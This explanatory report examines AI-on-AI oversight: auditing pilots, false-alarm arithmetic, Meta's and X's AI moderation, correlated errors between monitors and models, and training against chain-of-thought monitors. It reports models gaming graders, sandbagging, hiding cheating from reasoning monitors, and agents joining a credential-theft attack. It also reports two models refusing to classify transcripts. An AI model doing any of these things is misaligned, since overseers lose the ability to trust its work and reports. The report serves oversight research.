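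In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to build a program that could solve a programming problem. It found that it shared code with the grader, changed that code so that every answer would pass, and described what it was doing in its chain of thought. Every auditor caught this. The auditors missed some subtler reward hacking and at least roughly a fifth of the sandbagging. METR's earlier results suggest why sandbagging is harder to catch. Cheating usually leaves a trace in an agent's code, but deliberately poor work can look like honest failure unless the auditor can read the agent's reasoning. Access to that reasoning greatly improved METR's detection of sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking.

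The same results may not hold on real traffic, because the sandbagging examples were artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. METR warned that the collection also contained few natural examples of worrying behaviour and that they weren't very varied. An auditor could do well on these examples and still miss a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought to include.

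METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how a second method can expose an auditor's misses. METR looked for cheating in one set of runs by examining unusually high scores and by having a model read the runs. Both methods found the same two cases. The model found two more that the score check had missed, and the score check found one that the model had missed, so the model caught four of the five known cases. If the two methods' misses were unrelated, we would expect about six cases in total, including one that neither method found, though five cases are far too few for a dependable estimate.

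Hall and Thompson also tried to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the transcripts. They suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept close to METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that the models are reluctant to report on other AI systems. But they do suggest that a developer's safety training or filters may stop its model from doing the work outside auditors need. OpenAI helped METR's team get around the filters, but an investigator without the company's cooperation wouldn't have that help.

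Auditors in the pilot had a narrower task than METR's investigators, because they had to decide only whether a transcript contained a known type of misconduct. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators already knew that there had been serious misconduct. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. The investigators needed an accurate account of what the agents had done and why. A model could answer 98 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and still describe the theft of credentials too charitably.

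### What false alarms do to the people who read them

For routine monitoring, where most transcripts are innocent, a 5 per cent false-positive rate is a serious problem. Suppose a company has one million transcripts and 1,000 of them (0.1 per cent) contain a violation. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of violations will flag 950 of them. It will also flag 5 per cent of the 999,000 innocent transcripts, which is 49,950, so only about one flag in 54 will be real.

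Violations may be more common than that. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 per cent contained severe cases of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success. The table shows how much the rate of violations matters, and what a lower false-positive rate would change if the monitor still caught 95 per cent of violations.

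| Transcripts with a violation | False-positive rate | True flags per million transcripts | False flags per million transcripts | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 5% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

The last row is optimistic, because a threshold high enough to avoid nearly all false alarms would normally miss more violations too. OpenAI's March monitor raised so few alerts that its false-positive rate must have been far below 5 per cent. A high detection rate in the pilot is therefore weak evidence of how much such a monitor catches.

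Reading the 50,900 flags in the first row at half an hour each would take about 640 people a week. Someone reading 16 a day would find a real violation roughly every three days. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without opening it would be right 98 per cent of the time, so a manager who judged reviewers by accuracy alone might think this one was excellent. The temptation to dismiss flags this way may help explain why Anthropic's reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that automated checks had flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use.

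A company can also have people read only a sample of the flags. If they read 50 of the 50,900 at random, they have only a 61 per cent chance of seeing at least one real violation. They will do better by starting with the highest scores, provided the monitor scores real violations higher than false alarms. In an Anthropic experiment with three saboteur AI models, an automated auditor identified only one by itself. But it had ranked the right transcripts near the top, and a person who read some of those with the highest scores for worrying behaviour found the evidence needed to catch the other two. Ranking doesn't help with violations that get low scores, however, and an agent that has learned to make its transcript look innocent would probably get a low score.

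Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Estimating is easier because an analyst who knows the monitor's error rates can subtract the expected false alarms. If 2 per cent of transcripts contain a violation, an analyst who assumes a false-positive rate of 5 per cent when it is really 4.9 per cent will still get a close estimate of 1.9 per cent.

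The same small error ruins the estimate when violations are rare. If 0.1 per cent of the million transcripts contain a violation, the monitor will flag 49,901 of them. The analyst would expect 50,000 flags even if there were no violations, so the estimate comes out below zero. To measure the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, people would have to check about 180,000 transcripts without violations by hand, more than three times the number the monitor flagged.

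## Where do AI systems moderate or check other AI outside the laboratories?

Social networks, corporate compliance teams and at least one public body also use AI to check AI. They have the same problem with false alarms as the laboratories, but a false alarm on a social network can get somebody's post or account removed. The two largest cases are Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and X, formerly Twitter. X publishes the ratings and outcomes of its fact-checking notes, so outsiders can study them. Meta has published mostly averages and selected test results.

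### Meta's content moderation

Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026) that it would use more advanced AI systems to find and remove content that breaks its rules. It planned to introduce these systems over several years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to rely less on outside firms for human reviewers. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

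By June the timetable looked much shorter. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says Meta aims to automate more than 90 per cent of review work for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta's own language models would do most of it. The posts they check can come from people or from any company's text, image or video generator.

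In one of Meta's early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. The company's November figures, averaged over its newer systems, showed smaller gains, with 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and 10 per cent more violations found. Meta gave these figures in reply to a Guardian investigation, which *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) summarises. Employees had told the newspaper that layoffs had halved some moderation teams, and that the AI removed legitimate posts and handled nuance badly, especially outside English. Users can appeal, but an employee quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help.

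Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language, and nine in ten decisions are about posts in the most common languages. If AI makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes than the reviewers on those posts and 50 per cent more on the rest, it makes 13 per cent fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). Meta would need to publish error rates by language to settle the question.

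The outside evidence is also hard to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 (about 18 a month) and 657 in the first half of 2026 (about 110 a month). But the group counted only the takedowns it knew about, some of them may have been justified, and the 2026 count starts before Meta's March announcement.

None of these figures separates AI-made posts from the rest, so they can't show how many fakes Meta's systems miss or how often the systems mistake a real photograph for a fake. Better detection may not be enough. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has called the company's rules on AI deepfakes inadequate (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). It asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users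 report. The board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research into how platforms should use language models for moderation.

### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta also uses AI to check its own products before launch, including changes to its algorithms. The reviews look for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children, and an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires the privacy reviews. Until 2025, people did nearly all of this work. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automating its reviews of AI safety.

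Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met the requirements. Previously, a product couldn't launch until human assessors had approved it. Now people review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team asks for more feedback.

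This arrangement has two weaknesses that principal–agent theory would predict. An overseer that relies on a questionnaire depends on what the product team reports about its own work. And a team that can decide whether to involve a human reviewer has some of the power that Gujarat's plants had when they chose their own auditors. Zvika Krieger, formerly Meta's director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and have no incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks.

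Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing those decisions. How many mistakes the audits catch depends on how many decisions they cover. Suppose Meta automates 27,000 reviews a year and wrongly approves 1 per cent of them, or 270. Auditors who recheck a random 1 per cent of the automated reviews would expect to find about three of those mistakes. That would give them a rough estimate of the error rate but leave about 267 wrong approvals in place.

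By March 2026 the AI had better evidence to work from. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that it also scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers write the code, which can contradict a questionnaire. In most cases, he says, the AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. That sounds like more human review than NPR described, but he doesn't say how thorough the double-checking is. He also wants manual processes as the fallback. He claims better results but gives no error rates, no count of products the system stopped, and no comparison with the human reviewers it replaced.

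### Community Notes, where AI writes and people decide

X's Community Notes programme adds corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have been able to run AI systems that write notes. The posts these systems check may themselves be AI-made, and people decide through their ratings which of the systems' notes appear.

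AI writers quickly came to produce a large share of the Community Notes shown on X. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that they wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes on display, according to the news site Indicator. Indicator described the bots as anonymous, and R Street warned that nobody outside X knew who ran most of these accounts.

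Some of them probably belonged to X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's Community Writer, a system that uses several accounts and produced 52 per cent of the displayed notes in June. X's own AI had therefore become the platform's largest fact-checker within a year. The paper's authors work for SpaceXAI, which runs X and builds the Grok models that write the system's notes.

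X rewards AI writers for notes that raters like. Each writer has a hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes that had a fair chance of a rating.

If 25 of a writer's last 100 such notes were found helpful by raters and 5 were rejected, its hit rate is 20 per cent, and it may submit 500 notes a day. At a hit rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 50. This works somewhat like the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, except that it depends on raters' opinions instead of fresh measurements, so an accurate note that one political side dislikes does not raise the writer's hit rate.

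### What the volunteers never see

The Community Writer discards most of its work before anyone rates it. Over four weeks in June, the largest stream of candidate posts contained 682,889 posts, and Miller and colleagues report what happened to them:

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts in the stream | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| Grok drafts a note | 76,787 |
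| Other AI models let a note through to the volunteers | 8,981 |
| Volunteers' ratings put a note on display | 946 |

So volunteers rated the system's notes on only about one in 76 of these posts. The first filter also discarded posts that needed notes. The stream contained 73.4 per cent of the posts on which a human volunteer's note went on display, but only 55.8 per cent after filtering, so the filter removed about a quarter of the posts in the stream that people successfully corrected. Unlike a transcript that Anthropic's filters discard, a post that this filter rejects can still get a note from a volunteer, and the researchers used such notes to measure the loss.

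Another model deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time, but it removes many bad notes before volunteers can formally reject them. Miller and colleagues therefore measure low quality more fairly by counting deleted notes together with rejected ones.

### Are the AI notes any good?

R Street found that 18.0 per cent of AI notes went on display, compared with 8.9 per cent of human ones, but AI writers and volunteers choose different posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the MIT researchers Li and Bakker (2026) compared AI and human notes on the same set of posts and found the reverse. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months. Of its 1,614 notes, 13 per cent went on display, compared with 18 per cent of the 1,332 human notes.

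Timing explains at least part of this. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so when a post had both an AI note and a human note, the human one usually came first and collected more ratings. To account for this, Li and Bakker looked at people who had rated both notes on the same post. In 71 per cent of these comparisons, the person rated both notes the same. In the rest, the person rated the AI note higher 54 per cent of the time. Raters preferred the AI notes, but by much less than R Street's display rates suggest.

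The AI writers were worst at judging whether a post needed correcting. About 37 per cent of people who criticised an AI note called it unnecessary, compared with 26 per cent of those who criticised a human note on the same posts. The AI had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. In one of R Street's examples, an AI correctly wrote that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had said there.

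### When the post is AI-made

*The Synthetic Media Shift*, by Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), covers more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or video. The researchers classified the posts using keywords and an AI model, and a manual check confirmed about 90 per cent of the labels for AI-made material. The first note took a median of 11.3 hours to appear on AI-made videos and 9.1 hours on real videos with misleading captions. Once a note had been written, however, raters reached a verdict more often on the AI-made videos (36 per cent) than on the miscaptioned ones (30 per cent).

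These data end in January 2026, when people still wrote most of the notes, so they mainly describe people checking AI. Li and Bakker tested AI on the same task and found that its usual advantage over human writers was minimal or statistically insignificant on posts about AI-generated content. They attribute this to their system lacking the tools to run a reverse image search or look for the hidden watermarks that some generators add.

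R Street is more optimistic. It found that AI writers labelled 39 per cent of the posts they wrote about as manipulated media, compared with 13 per cent for human writers, and suggested that AI has a natural advantage at detecting fakes. But the AI writers may have chosen different posts or raised more false alarms. Li and Bakker's result is better evidence because it uses people's ratings of the notes. Specialised detectors may not solve the problem for long either. Chrysidis and colleagues found that both specialised detectors and general AI models got worse at telling real images from synthetic ones as the generators improved.

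On X, Grok can generate an image, answer a user who asks whether the image is real, and write the note about it. Volunteers who write notes also use it. Chrysidis and colleagues found that Grok accounted for 47 per cent of the references to particular AI systems in notes about images and 39 per cent in notes about videos. Some notes linked to Grok's replies as evidence. If raters rely on such a link, their judgement is no longer a separate check on Grok.

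A chatbot may not recognise an image it made. *AI's blind spot* (Tuoi Tre News, 2025), an AFP report, describes a viral fake photograph of a Philippine lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. When people asked the chatbot that had generated the picture whether it was real, the chatbot failed to identify it as fake. One failure is little evidence of how common the problem is, and none of these studies measures how accurate Grok's notes are on images that Grok made.

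### How much do people still decide?

Volunteers still decide which notes X displays, but AI now does more of the work before they decide. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts when someone requests one. People rate the draft and suggest changes. The system then "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement", according to an X statement quoted in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

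The arrangement also depends on people continuing to volunteer. Indicator describes research that found note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok launched on X. A second study found a similar fall in proposed notes but couldn't show that Grok had caused it. AI note writers, which were introduced later, don't seem to have driven human writers away, at least at first. R Street found that people wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout its seven-month study.

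Ratings are scarcer than notes, and most notes, whether written by people or AI, never get enough of them for a verdict. AI helps because its notes need fewer ratings. R Street calculated that X needed 304 ratings for each AI note it displayed and 908 for each human one. But among posts with a displayed note in June, 42 per cent had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues think this is because volunteers saw no need to write an alternative. It could also mean that nobody else had looked closely enough to write one.

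### A network for AI agents

Moltbook, a social network that Meta has bought, is supposed to have only AI agents as users, with people just watching. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, has said that he wrote none of the code and that his AI assistant, Clawd Clawderberg, built the whole platform, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, as did the agents the site was made for.

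An AI agent had therefore written whatever checks the site had on who could join, and they didn't work well. Engadget's *Meta is buying Moltbook, the ridiculous social network populated by AI bots* notes that people could pose as AI agents fairly easily. Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents when Meta bought it, but two independent studies found significantly fewer active ones. Without a reliable count, nobody can work out what share of the agents misbehaved or how much a moderator missed.

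### A public body that sorts AI incidents with AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of news about AI going wrong. An AI system reads each article and classifies it as an incident (AI has caused harm), a hazard (AI plausibly could cause harm) or background information. The database carries a disclaimer that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views. Researchers and officials could still use it to judge how often AI causes harm, and labelling mistakes could distort their estimates.

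One entry, the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), groups five articles about Meta's June plans. The AI labelled three of them hazards, one an incident and one background information. Some variation is reasonable because the articles differed, but the AI's explanations show that it applied its own test inconsistently. For one article, it classified biased moderation as only a potential risk because nobody had documented any harm. For another, it classified the bias as an incident even though its explanation stated that the article contained no specific cases of harm.

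Five articles aren't enough to estimate an error rate. To get one, the OECD could have people label a random sample of articles without seeing the AI's answers, and publish how often their labels matched the AI's.

### How this differs from monitoring inside a laboratory

| Case | Who built the overseer | What it checks | What people still decide | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's content moderation | Meta | Posts by people and by any company's AI | Appeals against disabled accounts, reports to the police | Company averages, with nothing separate on AI-made posts |
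| Meta's risk reviews | Meta | Meta's own products, including its algorithms | Novel and complex cases, plus checks of the AI's work | No published error rates |
| Community Notes | X and outside developers | Posts by people and by any company's AI, including Grok | Which notes go on display | Open data and several outside studies |
| The OECD's database | The OECD runs it | News reports about many companies' AI | How far to trust a label | No error rate, and inconsistent labels in one entry |

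Meta's risk reviews most resemble the monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic, because one company owns the product, the overseer and most of the evidence. On social networks, the overseer and the AI it checks only sometimes come from the same developer. For example, Grok may write a note about an image made with Google's or OpenAI's generator, and those companies have no say over the note.

The overseers also have different powers. Laboratory monitors mostly pass suspicious cases to staff, although some can now pause or block an agent. Meta's systems can remove a post, and a person may get involved only if the user appeals. The AI writers in Community Notes have the least power, since they can only propose a note, and the original post stays up whether or not the note is published.

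Mistakes on a social network are also easier for outsiders to find. Someone who wrongly loses an account can complain, whereas an AI agent's transcript has no author to object to a false alarm. Fakes that moderators miss stay online, where researchers can collect them, but outsiders can't collect unflagged transcripts from OpenAI or Anthropic unless the company agrees.

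## Do overseer and overseen make the same mistakes?

An overseer adds little if it fails on the same cases as the model it oversees or the monitor before it. A short formula shows how much these shared failures weaken oversight.

### What a second check adds

Suppose one overseer misses a share m₁ of violations and another misses a share m₂. The share that gets past both is

joint misses = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂)).

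The first term is what chance alone would produce. In the second term, ρ is the correlation between the two overseers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the overseers miss exactly the same cases.

Two overseers that each miss 10 per cent of violations together miss 1 per cent if their misses are uncorrelated. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they together miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. The second overseer then catches 45 per cent of the violations the first missed, instead of 90 per cent.

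| Correlation | Joint misses if each overseer misses 10% | Joint misses if each overseer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation matters more as overseers get better. At a correlation of 0.5, joint misses are 5.5 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent in the middle column, and about 50 times as common in the right-hand column. A company that multiplies the miss rates of two excellent monitors could therefore underestimate their joint miss rate by a very large factor.

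A moderate correlation can also mean that one model misses everything the other does. In the earlier example, OpenAI's strongest model missed 10 per cent of violations and an older one missed 30 per cent. If the older model missed everything the strongest one did, the correlation would be only about 0.51, because the older model would also miss another 20 per cent of violations that the strongest one caught.

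The formula also applies to an AI agent and its overseer. Suppose each would get 10 per cent of the same yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the agent will make a wrong decision and the overseer will approve it in 5.5 per cent of all cases.

Programs written independently can still share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. Over a million test inputs, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

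### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in AI models. The researchers took hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and one by Stanford (Helm). When two models got the same question wrong, the researchers checked whether both had chosen the same wrong answer.

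| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if they guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Effect of both models being more accurate (by one standard deviation) | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

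On Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared developer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their differences from human ratings was about 0.65.

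The leaderboard percentages can't go into the joint-miss formula, because they don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. But they matter for oversight, because an overseer will approve a wrong answer if it reaches the same one itself, and will at least notice a disagreement if it reaches a different one. The accuracy effect may be partly an artefact. Kim and his co-authors acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may choose them for good reasons.

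Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each gives to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two unrelated models that each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right agree 82 per cent of the time, because both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. This is the same case as the earlier example with 5.5 per cent joint misses.

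The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct, though the small model had scored only 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions. It marked a large Llama model, made by Meta, 67 per cent correct, though that model had scored only 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version.

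A judge can favour related models simply because it makes the same mistakes they do and so marks those mistakes as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, especially related ones, and too little to stronger ones. It underrated the stronger models because it couldn't recognise a right answer to a question it had got wrong. Models may also favour their own work for other reasons.

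Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that stronger models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. They caution that the correlation they found does not establish causation, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

### Does this still hold for newer models?

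Two studies from 2026 confirm that judges share many errors, and one of them casts doubt on how much a shared developer matters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. To find out how many independent judges the panel was worth, he used a standard statistical formula:

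effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where Kohli expected less than one such item by chance.

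Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for only 7 per cent of the gap on these items. However, in about half of the unanimous errors, the models labelled something a contradiction when most people didn't. The models may share a blind spot, or they may apply a stricter definition of contradiction. Either way, the effect is the same for a company deciding whether to trust a panel of monitors, if it wants them to apply the people's definition.

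Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The models chose correctly about 92 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-miss formula gives a similar figure, about 7.4, for two judges with this correlation that each err 8 per cent of the time.

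These three models come from three different companies. Across all the leading models tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The researchers had predicted that related models would share more errors. Among ten weaker judges, one dataset contradicted this prediction and another supported it. Kim and colleagues did find that sharing a developer had an effect, but it was mostly smaller than the effect of accuracy. A company that replaces its own monitor with an equally powerful one from a competitor may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

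Pairs of one leading and one weaker model shared far fewer errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. But a mixed panel isn't always better. On the same 400 pairs, the three leading models scored 93.3 per cent by majority vote, while a more independent panel of eleven stronger and weaker models scored 91.5 per cent. On a second dataset about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent.

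None of these studies had models look for misconduct in long transcripts, so a company shouldn't assume that a correlation of 0.56 applies to its monitors. It would need to measure the overlap on its own cases.

### Where the shared mistakes come from

Models from competing companies are trained on many of the same web pages. If thousands of programming tutorials present an insecure way of storing passwords as normal, a coding agent may copy it, and a monitor trained on the same tutorials may not flag it.

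A developer can also train one model on another's output, a method called distillation. The student model learns to imitate the teacher model's answers, including the wrong ones. A small monitor distilled from a company's main model may therefore share errors with it, even though the two were trained separately.

Developers also teach their models what good behaviour looks like, using their own guidelines, examples and automated graders. If those guidelines treat a questionable workaround as initiative, the agent learns to use it and the monitor learns to accept it. More web data won't correct this, because both models learned it from the same guidelines.

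The evidence doesn't show how much each of these routes contributes. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend towards similar errors in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later training plays a part. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models one common kind of reinforcement learning, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that training method alone doesn't explain the high correlation among the leading models.

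### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

When a developer distils a monitor from another model, the monitor may inherit that model's flaws even if the developer first removes the bad material from the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model could pick up a trait from a teacher through data that had nothing to do with the trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

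Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything other than numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat, although neither its training data nor its instructions mentioned cats.

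Cloud and his co-authors attributed this to the student and teacher starting with identical weights. In that case, a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to make its other behaviour more like the teacher's. A model with different starting weights would need different changes to produce the same numbers, and those needn't affect what it says about cats. Cloud's team found no transfer between models that had started from different weights.

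Later researchers have found some transfer between different models, but it is usually much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students did so, and the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, 19 per cent did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points. A few students gained far more, including one that gained 61 points.

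*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between companies' models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few per cent.

Abilities can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training a student on a better teacher's answers to general instructions raised its accuracy at counting letters by 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent. A student built on a different base model stayed at about 9.5 per cent, although it could learn the task when researchers trained it directly.

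Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common technique called LoRA, but not when they changed all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers with the same background instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without any, compared with 9 per cent before training. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they changed all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

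For oversight, the risk is greatest when a company builds its monitor from the same base model as the agent and trains it on the agent's output. The monitor might pick up a tendency towards misconduct even if the company removes every example of misconduct from that output. These experiments mostly concerned a liking for an animal, and they don't establish that a monitor would pick up leniency towards theft or sabotage. But using a competitor's model as the monitor would probably protect better against this kind of transfer than against ordinary errors, which models from different companies seem to share readily.

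### What happens when the overseer's verdicts become training data?

So far, the overseen model has stayed the same while the overseer checked it. That changes if the developer uses the overseer's verdicts to train the model, for example by giving it a lower reward whenever the monitor flags a run. The model can then get a higher reward either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't notice.

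Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 80 of them. The developer penalises the flagged runs. After training, the model no longer cheats in 50 of those 80 cases, but in the other 30 it has learned to cheat without being flagged. It now cheats in 50 runs instead of 100, which is an improvement. But undetected cheating has risen from 20 runs to 50, and the monitor's miss rate from 20 to 100 per cent. Because the monitor no longer flags any runs, anyone who looked only at the flags would think the cheating had stopped.

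Researchers at OpenAI tested this in 2025, in *CoT Monitoring*, by adding a chain-of-thought monitor to a model's training reward. Light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but, as thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, with enough pressure the models learned to hide their intentions in the chain of thought. He advises training a model only on its final output, and never on its reasoning or the methods its developer uses to detect misbehaviour.

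Google later said in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that it had accidentally broken this rule by letting a penalty for taking shortcuts reach a model's written reasoning. It estimated the effect from a small training run that wasn't part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with the figures from the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

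During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If cheating itself also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned cases would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning could therefore have reported that cheating was falling when it was rising.

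In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run. But this was one small run, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a full-scale model.

OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought seems to have done less damage, although it affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's main monitor in March. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment from Redwood Research, judges that the evidence from OpenAI's investigation removed 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. The different outcomes at OpenAI and Google are compatible with the 2025 experiment, in which the amount of training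 pressure determined whether the models learned to hide.

A monitor's verdicts can influence a model even if they are never part of its training reward. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it may choose the best-behaved version or the one whose misbehaviour the monitor is worst at detecting. The same can happen if engineers keep changing the training process until the flags stop.

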